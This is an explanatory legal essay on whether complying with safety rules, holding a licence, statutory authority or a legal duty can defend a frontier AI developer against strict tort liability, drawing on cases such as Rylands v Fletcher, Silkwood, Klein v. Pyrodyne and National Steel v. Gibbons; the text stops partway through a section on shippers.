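# Regulatory Compliance, Statutory Authority and Public Duty as Defences to Strict Liability for Frontier AI

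## What is strict liability, and how could government approval displace it?

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever caused the injury. Usually the victim has to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability is an exception that makes defendants pay for the harm an activity causes, however careful they were. American courts apply it to a limited set of activities that stay highly risky even when done well, such as blasting with dynamite. Some lawyers and campaigners now want to add frontier AI development, meaning the training and release of the most capable general-purpose models.

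Dangerous industries usually operate with the state's knowledge. A regulator may have written safety rules for the work, or an army may have ordered it. If the work causes harm, the company can argue that it should not have to pay because it did what the government allowed or wanted. The law accepts that argument only in some settings.

### Negligence and strict liability

*Strict Liability*, a set of law-school teaching notes, gives the example of a farmer who burns off the dry straw on his fields. He takes every reasonable precaution, but about one in ten such fires still escapes, usually causing substantial damage next door. This time the wind rises and the fire reaches his neighbour's land.

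In negligence the neighbour probably loses, because she cannot name a precaution the farmer should have taken but didn't. Under strict liability she wins once she shows that his fire caused her loss. Suppose an escaped fire does $100,000 of damage, so that each burn costs the neighbours $10,000 on average. Strict liability makes the farmer bear that cost, which gives him reason to consider it when he decides whether to burn the straw or get rid of it some other way.

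She could argue that burning straw at all was careless, but courts seldom take negligence that far. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or required such a large car. Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009), treats this gap in negligence law as one of the main reasons for strict liability. Another is fairness, because a few people impose an unusual risk on neighbours who impose nothing similar in return.

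### The flooded mine

The modern rule of strict liability goes back to the flooding of an English coal mine. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks wanted a reservoir to supply their mill. According to H2O's *Fletcher v. Rylands*, an open casebook's account of the dispute, everyone agreed that the two men had taken due care in choosing competent engineers. The engineers found five old shafts under the site, packed with soil, and did not recognise them as mine workings. In December 1860, with water in the reservoir, one of the shafts gave way. The water ran down into abandoned tunnels and from there into Thomas Fletcher's mine, because his own digging had already broken through into the tunnels.

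In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held mill owners liable to Fletcher although they had not been careless themselves. The judges proceeded on the basis that the owners' engineer and contractor had been careless, but Fletcher did not have to attribute that carelessness to the owners. Lord Cairns endorsed the rule, stated by Mr Justice Blackburn in the court below, that a person who, for his own purposes, collects something on his land that will do damage if it gets out "must keep it in at his peril". Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Lord Cranworth added that the owner is liable for the damage "however careful he may have been".

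Blackburn said that the victim's own fault could excuse a defendant, and perhaps an act of God could too. He did not decide what else might count, because the facts raised no such excuse. Nobody in the case relied on permission from the state, so the judges did not have to decide whether that would be an excuse.

### The American tests

American courts adopted and reworked the rule. The most influential versions appear in the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, which binds a court only where that court adopts it. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, makes anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" liable for the resulting harm to people, land or belongings, even if they exercised "the utmost care". This liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. For example, a blasting company is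 strictly liable for injuries caused by flying rock, but not for those of a visitor who trips over a cable.

Section 520 gives six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

1. how high the risk of some harm is
2. how serious the harm is likely to be
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is out of the ordinary
5. how badly it suits the place where it goes on
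6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judges weigh these together, and they can disagree about the same activity. In *Gallagher v. H.V. Pierhomes, LLC* (2008), a builder drove piles into Baltimore's harbour for 58 townhouses. Michela Gallagher lived 325 feet away in a house built just before the War of 1812, and its walls cracked. A jury awarded her $55,189.14, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland upheld that decision because it did not consider this pile driving abnormally dangerous. Courts in Connecticut and Minnesota had already reached the opposite conclusion about pile driving. The builder had also spent about two years getting permits from the US Army Corps of Engineers, the state environment department and the city. Because the court decided the appeal on how to classify the activity, it did not have to decide whether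 the permits would have excused the damage.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Simons explains that the drafters deliberately removed the activity's value to the community from the test. Under the older test, a developer could offer official backing as evidence that its work was valuable, and so stay out of the strict-liability category. That evidence has no obvious place in the newer test, so the developer must look for a separate defence.

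### Who wants strict liability for frontier AI

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that frontier development meets both conditions of section 20. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) is plainly not a common activity. A system that could plausibly do more than $500 million of damage, and that nobody knows how to make safe, poses a highly significant risk however careful its developer is. Weil accepts that courts may be reluctant to reach this conclusion about software.

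Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues more narrowly that some uses of AI qualify as abnormally dangerous. Henson's test case is a tool that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones. Henson would also drop the factors about common usage and location, which fit AI poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, prefers legislation to waiting for judges. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would have a state legislature declare frontier development abnormally dangerous.

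Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability. Negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Ramakrishnan's main worry about strict liability is that developers will hold back useful capabilities if they must pay for all the harm from a model while strangers enjoy much of the benefit. Ramakrishnan also thinks the threat of tort suits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

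The two sides also differ over what should happen to tort law once proper regulation exists. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had earlier described it as mostly a "gap-filler" until then, and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals with the core problem directly. Someone who sees tort law as a stopgap has some reason to limit it once a regulator approves a model. But the two positions are less far apart than this makes them sound, since Ramakrishnan would keep the courts as a backstop even under substantial regulation, in case industry captures the regulator or the regulator lacks expertise.

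If courts or legislatures adopt strict liability for frontier AI, a developer whose model has done serious damage can no longer escape liability by proving that it was careful. It may well argue instead that the government approved its conduct.

### Five things "the government approved it" can mean

- The developer obeyed a safety rule. It ran every bioweapons test that a state statute requires, and its model helped someone make a pathogen anyway.
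- The developer held a licence. A federal office cleared a new model for release, and the model disabled a city's water supply.
- A statute authorised the harm. The legislature allowed an AI system to cut power to whole districts in an emergency, and a cold store lost its stock.
- The law compelled the developer to act. A wartime order forced it to keep running a model that it wanted to shut down.
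- The developer worked under a government contract. It built a hacking model to a defence department's specification, and the attack spread to a hospital.

A safety rule is general, and the people who wrote it may never have heard of the model that caused the harm. A licence at least means that officials considered this developer's application. Neither normally gives permission to injure anyone. The Baltimore permits, for example, allowed the builder to drive piles but not to crack Gallagher's walls. A licence can also bring heavier liability, as Henson describes in the case of American nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must hold a licence and buy insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that first layer of cover, every licensed operator contributes a share up to a limit. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also waive their defences,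 so a victim has to prove only the damage and its cause.

Statutory authority, a defence in English and related law, goes further than a licence because the legislature has authorised the activity together with its inevitable consequences. In the power-cut example, the legislature accepted the loss of stock when it allowed the cuts. The statute would be a much weaker defence if the system had cut off the wrong district by mistake.

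Legal compulsion limits the developer's choice. Blackburn's rule covered a person acting "for his own purposes", and Simons notes that the Restatement (Second) justifies strict liability in the same words without explaining them. A company that acts because the law orders it to is not obviously pursuing its own purposes, and the Restatement has a public-duty exception for dangerous activities that the law obliges a defendant to carry on. It is harder to describe a contractor this way, since it chose the work and was paid for it. A contractor usually argues that it followed the government's specifications, which is the basis of a federal rule called the government contractor defence.

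Several arguments against strict liability can apply to a single project. For example, a laboratory with a defence contract may also hold a licence and follow published safety rules, and each fact supports a different argument with its own limits.

### Who pays in the end

The legal devices that protect a developer also differ, and people use their names loosely. In the example used here, a hospital loses $100 million when a model attacks its systems, and the developer would owe the whole sum under strict liability.

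| Device | What it is | Who bears the $100 million | What the hospital can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | A reason in law why a particular claim fails | The hospital | Anything the defence does not cover, such as negligence |
| Immunity | A bar on suing a particular person or class of persons | The hospital, unless someone without immunity is also liable | Claims against others, or against a government that has consented to suit |
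| Preemption | Federal law displaces a claim under state law | The hospital, unless federal law provides compensation | Any federal remedy, and state claims that the federal law leaves alone |
| Indemnity | Someone else's promise to cover the developer's liability | Whoever made the promise, perhaps the taxpayer | The full claim |

All four can leave the developer with nothing to pay. An indemnity is very different from the other three for the hospital, because the hospital keeps its claim and only the source of the money changes. A government that wants a laboratory to take on dangerous work can therefore use an indemnity to protect the laboratory without leaving victims to bear the loss.

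Immunity depends on who the defendant is. Weil mentions sovereign immunity, which generally shields governments from liability, and a 2005 federal statute that protects gun makers and dealers when other people commit crimes with their products. Price-Anderson also caps liability. Under a $60 million cap, the hospital would recover $60 million and bear the other $40 million itself, unless the government had agreed to cover the rest.

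A defence may also defeat only the strict-liability claim. The hospital could then sue in negligence and still recover the full $100 million if it proved carelessness. Whether it could prove this depends on the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls the burden impossible, because the design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful, and proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from a model's malfunction alone if the malfunction is bad enough.

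## Why has obeying safety rules not usually been a defence?

A developer that followed every safety rule and still caused harm would cite its compliance as a defence. Companies in older industries have made the same argument for decades, but American courts seldom accept compliance as a complete defence, even in negligence cases, where the dispute is about how careful the defendant was.

### Compliance in negligence cases

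In negligence, breaking a safety rule matters much more than obeying one. Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) treats a person as negligent if, without an excuse, they break a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim (reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School, *Restatement (3d) on Torts*, 2010). The victim then doesn't have to show separately what a reasonable person would have done.

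A defendant who obeyed the statute gets no matching benefit. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second), a jury can still find negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) keeps that rule and treats compliance as evidence of care, which the jury weighs with the other evidence. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article, describes this as the courts' uniform approach. Critics wanted compliance to count for more in cases about faulty products, but the American Law Institute largely declined to change the rule.

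The usual reason is that safety rules set a minimum. A driver who does 55 miles an hour in thick fog obeys a limit of 60, but whoever chose that limit was probably thinking of ordinary weather. Similarly, a jury could find an AI developer careless if the developer ran every test that a statute lists, noticed an alarming result that none of those tests covers, and released the model anyway.

Under a special rule in Section 16, a court cannot find a defendant negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. For example, a privacy statute might require a developer to delete users' conversations after 30 days. A victim could not then argue that the developer should have kept them for a year to catch an attacker, but she could still argue that it should have checked them during the 30 days. If the statute only allowed deletion, the special rule would not apply.

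Compliance sometimes counts for more than this. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, separates regulations that set a minimum from those that fully resolve the safety question in dispute. Geistfeld argues that courts defer to a regulator's policy decision when it bears on the issue in the tort claim, even if no statute obliges them to. On this view, a developer gains little by proving that it passed a general inspection, but has a better argument if the regulator considered and rejected the specific precaution that the victim says was needed.

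### A plant that obeys every rule

Compliance is even less useful as a defence under strict liability. It can help show that the defendant was careful, but the victim's claim does not depend on the defendant having been careless.

The teaching notes *Strict Liability* illustrate this with an imaginary manufacturer, the Malloy Company, which makes computer components that the modern economy needs. Its plant is surrounded mostly by homes. The process leaves a toxic chemical, which Malloy stores in bins with reasonable care and in line with the regulations. Even in normal operation, workers often have to open the lids for a while. Wind can then carry fumes to the neighbours, which is quite likely over time, and the fumes can easily cause serious illness.

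A neighbour who fell ill would probably lose a negligence claim, because Malloy did what a reasonable company would do. The notes present the case as an exercise and give no answer under strict liability, but section 20 of the Restatement (Third) seems to favour the neighbour, because a highly significant risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care and few people keep bins of toxic chemicals. The importance of the components does not help Malloy, because it is not a factor in the newer test.

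Following the rules still reduces the damages Malloy pays under strict liability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regulations cut the yearly chance of a harmful release from 30% to 10%, and that each release causes $2 million of illness. The average yearly harm then falls from $600,000 to $200,000. Malloy pays for that harm, so complying saves it $400,000 a year, less the cost of the precautions. A compliance defence would also shift the remaining $200,000 to the neighbours.

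A real court might not apply strict liability to Malloy's plant. A comment on jury instructions from Illinois Courts cites a federal appeals court decision that refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, as abnormally dangerous. It also cites an Illinois decision that a plaintiff had not alleged enough facts to show that storing flammable chemicals in a particular warehouse was abnormally dangerous.

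### Crop spraying and fireworks

Patrick and Dorothy Langan grew organic vegetables in Washington State. In June 1973 a helicopter sprayed a neighbouring farm with pesticide, and some of it landed on the Langans' crops. A laboratory found 1.4 parts per million on the plants, which was within the federal limit of 2.0 for tomatoes and beans. But the Langans' organic growers' association banned such pesticides and withdrew their certification. They pulled up the tomatoes and beans, and a jury awarded them $5,500.

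In *Langan v. Valicopters, Inc.* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court upheld the award under strict liability. Spray drift depends on droplet size, the air the aircraft disturbs and the weather, and there was no evidence that anyone could eliminate it. The judges noted that state law required farmers to control pests, but they did not think this duty allowed farmers to ruin a neighbour's organic crop without paying for it.

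Regulation helped the Langans' argument. The Washington Supreme Court drew on *Loe v. Lenhardt* (1961), an Oregon case in which the judges had treated the crop-spraying laws of 29 states as evidence that spraying was dangerous.

The same court took a similar view of fireworks in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991). At a Fourth of July show in 1987, something knocked over one of Pyrodyne's launch tubes. Its shell flew 500 feet parallel to the ground and exploded near the crowd, setting Danny Klein's clothes on fire, burning his face and seriously injuring his eyes.

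Washington allowed only licensed operators to put on public fireworks displays, and applicants had to pass a written examination and have helped to fire at least six public displays. Pyrodyne argued that following the regulations removed the high risk. The Washington Supreme Court replied that the regulations reduced the risk but could not eliminate it, and that the need for so many rules showed how dangerous the displays were.

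Washington also required at least $1 million of insurance or an equivalent bond for each show. The court acknowledged in a footnote that compulsory insurance alone doesn't prove that an activity is abnormally dangerous, since drivers have to insure too. But it thought a requirement of this size suggested that the legislature expected a high risk even when operators took the proper precautions. The court also found a separate basis for strict liability in the statute, because it required the bond to cover "all damages" from the display as well as damage from negligence. All nine judges agreed that the statute made Pyrodyne liable, but three rejected the argument that fireworks displays were abnormally dangerous.

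Blasting is a close comparison. Washington courts already held people who detonate dynamite strictly liable, and the Washington Supreme Court pointed out that licensed experts do both jobs for profit. It did not suggest that a blaster's licence would reduce that liability. In *Langan* it had also quoted an Oregon blasting case in which the judges accepted that blasting was lawful, then asked whether the blaster or an uninvolved landowner should bear the loss.

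However, these cases did not involve defendants who had clearly obeyed every rule. Patrick Langan testified that the helicopter sprayed while flying low over his house, which a state rule prohibited. The Kleins alleged that Pyrodyne had failed to bury its mortars properly and had let spectators stand too close. The judges' reasoning would still apply to an operator who had obeyed every rule, because they relied on the risk that remains even with full compliance.

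### Karen Silkwood and the plutonium plant

The best-known case on compliance, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), involved a much more heavily regulated business. In 1974 Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for reactors. The company held a federal licence, and the Atomic Energy Commission, later replaced by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supervised it.

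On November 5 Silkwood was polishing plutonium samples in a sealed box fitted with gloves. Monitors found contamination on her hands, neck and hair and in her nostrils, and staff cleaned it off. They found more the next day, after she had done only paperwork. On November 7 she arrived at work with high levels of contamination. A company team found plutonium in several rooms of her apartment, some 20 miles from the plant according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1979). Many of her belongings had to be discarded. She died in an unrelated car crash on November 13.

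Her father sued on behalf of her estate. Kerr-McGee accepted that the plutonium came from its plant but alleged that Silkwood had taken it herself to embarrass the company. The jury rejected this. Someone had added plutonium to her urine samples, and the trial never established who. The encyclopedia entry *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* quotes the judge's instruction that the company was liable if the damage "resulted from the operation of this plant". The jury awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for property and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate.

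The evidence on compliance was mixed. The regulator investigated the incident and found only one breach, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. One of its officials testified that the plant had caused no serious exposures among staff, but did not think that Kerr-McGee was keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", as the regulations required. The company also could not account for 4.4 of the 842 kilograms of plutonium it had received between 1972 and 1976. This was 0.522% of the total, above the permitted limit of 0.5%.

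The trial judge held that a company could not prove it had kept radiation as low as reasonably achievable just by staying under a fixed limit. An AI statute that required "reasonable" safeguards could cause the same difficulty. A developer could prove compliance only by proving that it had behaved reasonably, so the court would end up deciding a negligence case.

Kerr-McGee appealed to the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, arguing that substantial compliance with federal rules prevented strict liability. The court rejected this argument and upheld the $5,000 award for property under strict liability, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1981). It cancelled the $500,000 award for personal injury because Oklahoma's workers' compensation scheme was the only remedy for that injury, and the punitive damages because it thought federal law had displaced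 them.

Only the punitive damages reached the U.S. Supreme Court. A year earlier, the justices had held that the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety. Kerr-McGee argued that awarding $10 million in punitive damages under state law amounted to state safety regulation. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice White wrote for the majority that Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured by radiation and had assumed that they could sue under state law. He accepted that this fit poorly with exclusive federal regulation, but concluded that Congress had meant "to stand by both concepts and to tolerate whatever tension there was between them". Federal law would defeat an award only if federal and state standards conflicted irreconcilably or the award frustrated a federal objective.

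Justice Blackmun noted in dissent that the $10 million punitive award was 100 times the largest fine the regulator could impose for a single violation. He feared that a company which kept to the federal standard would face larger and larger awards until it adopted whatever standard juries preferred. Justice Powell objected that the trial judge had told jurors they could disregard regulations that "defy human credence". He also thought it unfair to punish a company when the regulator had found no significant breach.

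Neither dissent objected to compensation. Blackmun explained that a company ordered to compensate a victim, under negligence or strict liability, "remains free to continue operating under federal standards" and pays for the injuries that result. Powell thought it reasonable to make a nuclear plant pay "even without fault on its part". The justices divided over punishment, but all nine accepted that a federally licensed company might have to compensate people it injured even if it had not been careless.

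The Supreme Court decided only whether federal law displaced the award, so Oklahoma law could still have provided a compliance defence. The Tenth Circuit considered that question in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corporation* (1985). Oklahoma's highest court had already held that obeying a statute does not settle whether someone was negligent, and the Tenth Circuit predicted that the state court would not let substantial compliance block punitive damages either. The Tenth Circuit still ordered a new trial on punitive damages, because a jury could not punish the company for an injury that workers' compensation covered. The parties settled in August 1986 for $1.38 million.

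*Silkwood* is therefore good authority that a licence and a favourable inspection do not prevent strict liability. It is weaker evidence about a company with a perfect record, because the jury also found Kerr-McGee negligent. In later nuclear cases, some federal courts have let operators rely on compliance with federal radiation dose limits.

### Does regulation make the activity safe enough?

A company can also use its compliance earlier in the case, to argue that its activity is not abnormally dangerous. If good regulation has reduced the risk to an ordinary level, the company should face only a negligence claim.

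Gerald Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) reviewed roughly 100 American decisions and found that plaintiffs rarely succeeded. Courts usually decided, often without relying on any evidence in the record, that reasonable care could make the activity safe enough, and they cited government regulation as a reason to think so. Under the Restatement (Second), the question is whether care can eliminate the high risk, but Boston found that courts asked only whether care could reduce it to an acceptable level.

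The result can also depend on how a court describes the activity. In Boston's example, no amount of care makes a leaking underground petrol tank harmless, but care can prevent most harm from storing petrol in sound tanks. Most courts choose the broader description, storing petrol. An AI developer would likewise prefer "training language models" to "releasing a model that can design a pathogen".

In *Klein*, Justice Dolliver was one of three judges who did not think that fireworks displays were abnormally dangerous, though he had written the *Langan* opinion 14 years earlier. He wrote that nothing in life is free of risk, and that the test requires only that care remove the *high* risk. He argued, as an AI developer might, that the legislature had decided that its licensing and safety rules did so. The majority answered that firing powerful explosives near a crowd remains highly risky even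 when the operator follows the rules.

Some judges treat regulation as proof of danger, while others treat it as proof that the danger is under control. Regulation alone proves neither, since legislatures regulate hairdressing as well as dynamite. Evidence of how often things go wrong when operators comply would be more useful. The Washington judges had some evidence of this kind in *Langan*, where they cited scientists who thought it impossible to eliminate drift with the equipment of the time. A frontier developer would need to show that models which pass the required tests seldom cause serious harm, but there is little experience to draw on for the worst kinds of harm.

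An activity can also leave the category by becoming common. Texas A&M's *50 State Survey* (2020) reports that courts in Arkansas no longer consider crop dusting inherently dangerous, partly because aviation is now commonplace. The Washington Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987), where it applied negligence to damage from a plane that crash-landed on someone's property. By then, according to vLex's *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Co. of Washington*, only six states still imposed strict liability for such damage, and only on the aircraft's owner.

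### Has the legislature already decided?

Another objection is that courts may upset a compromise worked out by elected representatives if they add strict liability. A legislature that licenses an activity and writes detailed rules for it has presumably considered the benefits and the dangers. Dolliver argued this in *Klein* as well. Washington's officials could license a fireworks operator only after finding that the licence would not be contrary to public safety, and he thought such a comprehensive statute left no room for judges to add strict liability.

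Courts sometimes adopt a legislature's compromise without being ordered to. Geistfeld gives the example of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the California Supreme Court had to decide whether a psychotherapist must protect someone whom a patient might attack. California's legislature had already weighed patients' privacy against public safety when it wrote the rules of evidence, and had made an exception to confidentiality for dangerous patients. The judges relied on that choice when they held that therapists have this duty, so deference to the legislature can also count against a defendant.

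Obeying safety rules has not usually been a defence to strict liability because a statute can determine who may carry on an activity and how without determining who pays when it injures someone despite the precautions. Washington's pest-control law, for example, required farmers to deal with beetles but did not mention losses to an organic grower next door. The judges in *Langan* filled that gap by asking who profited from the spraying and who had suffered through no fault of their own.

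The objection is much stronger when a statute deals with compensation. Congress can displace state claims altogether, as pesticide makers say it did for some warnings on federally approved labels. A legislature might also choose a compliance defence for economic reasons, if it trusted the regulator to set the right level of safety. But a statute that deals with compensation can also favour the victim. The fireworks law did, which is why Dolliver voted to hold Pyrodyne liable even though he thought his colleagues were wrong about the common law.

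## When does a legal duty to carry on a dangerous activity remove strict liability?

A company licensed to do dangerous work could usually have chosen not to do it, but a railroad that serves the general public has to accept dynamite or chlorine from any customer who makes a reasonable request. If the cargo explodes and nobody can show that the railroad was careless, the usual American view is that the railroad does not have to pay.

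### The wording of the exception

Under section 521 of the Restatement (Second), strict liability does not cover an abnormally dangerous activity "carried on in pursuance of a public duty imposed upon the actor". The duty must fall on the defendant as a public officer, a public employee or a common carrier, meaning a transporter that must accept goods from anyone. Comment a, which the dissenting judges quoted in the Supreme Court of Iowa's *National Steel Service Center v. Gibbons* (1982), uses explosives as an example. A common carrier escapes strict liability for an explosion only "in so far as it is required to carry" the explosives, and it is still liable if it handles them carelessly.

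Section 24(b) of the Restatement (Third) exempts anyone who carries on the activity under an obligation imposed by law, without listing eligible defendants. If a statute ordered a private chemical company to keep a dangerous plant open, the company might fall outside section 521 because it is neither an official nor a carrier, but it would fit the newer wording.

Both versions build on *Rylands*, which limited strict liability to people who act for their own purposes. Boston quotes a 1934 note by Francis Bohlen, who drafted the first Restatement, about dangerous activities with a purpose "purely personal to the actor". A railroad that must load someone else's dynamite doesn't fit that description well, even though it earns money from the freight. The Ninth Circuit treated the public-duty exception as a consequence of the same idea in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008),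 a case about a wartime plutonium plant.

### The dynamite on the pier

The leading case for the exception arose from a dynamite explosion in Jersey City (Foland, 2009, *Common Carriage and Liability in the Rail Transportation of Toxic Inhalation Hazard*). In January 1911, the Central Railroad of New Jersey left a boxcar with 670 cases of dynamite on a pier there. The dynamite exploded on February 1 as workmen moved some of the cases towards a boat, killing at least 24 people and destroying the pier and a Norwegian freighter, the *Ingrid*. Investigators never found the cause, and the blast had probably burned any evidence of it.

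The freighter's owners could not prove negligence, so they relied on *Rylands*. In *Actiesselskabet Ingrid v. Central Railroad Co. of New Jersey* (1914), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected their claim. The judges thought it would be "an extraordinary doctrine" to legally require a railroad to carry dynamite and then make it insure everyone the dynamite might hurt. In their view, the public must accept the danger that remains when a carrier does its duty carefully.

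That conclusion was easier to reach in 1914 than it would be today. The judges doubted that *Rylands* was good law in America and believed that the victim of an accident normally has no claim unless someone was at fault. By the 1930s, according to Boston, close to half of American jurisdictions had adopted *Rylands* or some version of it. The American Law Institute still included the railroads' protection in its first Restatement in 1938, so an exception to strict liability was based on a decision that had mostly rejected strict liability.

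Later courts applied the exception to other cargo. *Common Carriers and Risk Distribution* (Roberts, 1978) mentions a 1964 Connecticut case in which a load of chemicals exploded and killed four firemen. The Ninth Circuit also cited a Wisconsin case about a derailed train that spilled carbolic acid and a Missouri case about a transporter of explosives. It concluded that courts have generally protected defendants only to the extent that the law required them to do the dangerous work and gave them little discretion over how to do it.

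*Pope v. Edward M. Rude Carrier Corp.* (1953), a West Virginia decision on the list, fits this description less well. After a truck full of dynamite exploded, the court stressed that the trucking company had a *right* to carry dynamite under its federal licence. That reasoning is closer to the licence argument that failed for the fireworks company in *Klein* than to an argument that the law compelled the company to carry the dynamite.

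### Bombs at Roseville, propane in Iowa

On April 28, 1973, about eighteen boxcars of bombs exploded in a railroad yard at Roseville, California. The Southern Pacific was hauling them from Nevada to the coast under a contract with the Navy. Nobody died, according to Foland, but many people sued over injuries and property damage. The railroad asked the court to dismiss their strict-liability claims because it had a duty to carry the bombs.

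In *Chavez v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co* (1976), Chief Judge MacBride of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to exempt a railroad from strict liability on the ground that it had a legal duty to carry dangerous cargo. California's courts had never decided the point, so he had to predict how they would rule. He accepted that the railroad would have a good argument if strict liability rested on fairness alone, because when the law makes a carrier take dangerous cargo, the public has created the danger and "the carrier is innocent".

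But California courts also used strict liability to spread losses. A railroad that must pay for an explosion can charge thousands of customers slightly more, whereas the same loss could ruin a single family. Customers also see from the higher price the full cost of the service, including accidents. MacBride pointed out that these benefits are the same whether or not the railroad could have refused the bombs.

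He found support in two earlier California cases. In one, a fumigator's licence to use a lethal gas did not protect him when the gas leaked through cracks in a building and injured someone. In the other, an Air Force contract did not protect Lockheed when its rocket motor test shook the ground and damaged nearby property.

The ruling only allowed the claims to continue. The railroad had not disputed that moving bombs was abnormally dangerous, so MacBride did not decide that question. He also did not decide whether the railroad had a duty to carry these bombs, which the plaintiffs denied.

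The Supreme Court of Iowa followed *Chavez* in 1982, in a case where the exception would have left the victim without compensation. On September 1, 1975, a Rock Island train pulling eleven tank cars of propane derailed. Four of the cars exploded and badly damaged National Steel's warehouse, a loss the jury put at $443,623. National Steel also claimed negligence, but the trial judge rejected its allegations of specific careless acts, and the jury declined to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

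The railroad argued that it could not raise its rates to pay for past accidents. The Iowa judges replied that it could account for the risk of future accidents when setting its rates. The railroad also pointed out that it was bankrupt, while National Steel had insurance for all but $5,000 of its loss. The judges did not want the result to depend on the parties' finances in each case. They thought carriers could usually bear such losses more easily than the people whose property they damaged.

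They also noted that the railroad, unlike National Steel, was part of the dangerous enterprise. It was better placed to investigate accidents and develop safer equipment, and liability would encourage it to do so. Two judges dissented. Justice Allbee gave more weight to the American Law Institute's considered view than to the reasoning of one federal trial judge in California.

### A petrol trailer with no duty behind it

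MacBride expected California to follow *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), from the Washington Supreme Court. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol had overturned and spilled most of its load onto a road. When a car drove past, the fumes caught fire and killed the girl inside. The judges held the trucking company strictly liable, reasoning that the loss should fall on the party whose acts had made it possible, and that fires like this often destroy the evidence a victim would need to prove negligence. Justice Rosellini added that a commercial transporter can spread the loss among its customers.

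*Siegler* gives opponents of the exception only limited support. Roberts, who supports strict liability for carriers, criticises the judges for never considering section 521. The Ninth Circuit explains the case more simply, saying that the trucking company had no legal obligation to carry the petrol. On that reading, a company could be strictly liable for a load it chose to carry but exempt for an identical load that the law required it to accept. This leaves *Chavez* and *National Steel* as the two clear decisions against the exception.

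### Is it fair to make the railroad pay?

The loss-spreading argument applies too widely. A large company can usually absorb a loss more easily than its victim, whether or not its activity is dangerous. If that were enough to justify strict liability, courts would have little reason to limit it to abnormally dangerous activities. In *National Steel*, insurance had already spread almost all of the loss, so the judgment mainly moved it from an insurer to a bankrupt railroad.

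The fairness argument also has a weakness. A railroad can't refuse the most dangerous cargo and carry the rest, but it chooses to become a common carrier knowing that dangerous cargo comes with the business.

Whether liability is unfair to the railroad depends largely on what it can charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it hauls 10,000 carloads of chlorine a year, and that accidents that reasonable care would not prevent cause $5 million of harm in an average year. A surcharge of $500 per carload would cover this, so the buyers of chlorine would pay for the danger and the railroad would lose nothing by obeying the law. If a regulator limited the surcharge to $100, the railroad would lose $4 million a year on traffic it could not refuse.

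Roberts argues that it is fair for the public to pay for accidents through higher prices, because the public makes railroads carry dangerous goods. This assumes that railroads can pass the cost on. Foland, a former supervisor at the Norfolk Southern railroad, doubts that the extra revenue would be enough. Toxic gases are a tiny part of rail traffic, and public data do not show how much railroads earn from them. A single accident can also be very expensive. After butadiene leaked from a tank car and exploded in New Orleans in 1987, the railroad CSX faced damages of more than $850 million.

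Regulators can also disallow some costs. The Supreme Court of Iowa discussed a case in which the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroad rates, had rejected rates that included the cost of a safety measure it considered unnecessary. But the railroads had chosen that precaution. In another case, a federal appeals court had held that the Commission could take possible accident liability into account.

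A legal duty to carry on an activity also weakens one economic reason for strict liability, which is that it normally encourages a company to do less of a dangerous activity. A railroad that has to accept every load can't cut back. It can still buy safer equipment, and higher freight charges may persuade its customers to ship less.

The argument about destroyed evidence is weaker. Simons agrees with the Restatement (Third) that negligence law can deal with this problem. A court can let the jury infer carelessness from the accident or make the defendant prove that it was careful. The jury in *National Steel* had the chance to infer carelessness and did not.

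The case for exempting a carrier is therefore strongest when it can neither refuse the cargo nor charge for the risk. If it can charge, its duty to accept the cargo is a poor reason to make the neighbours bear the loss.

### Who pays when the railroad is exempt?

If the railroad is exempt and nobody can prove negligence, the victims bear the loss unless someone else is strictly liable. The obvious candidate is the shipper, the company that sends the dangerous goods.

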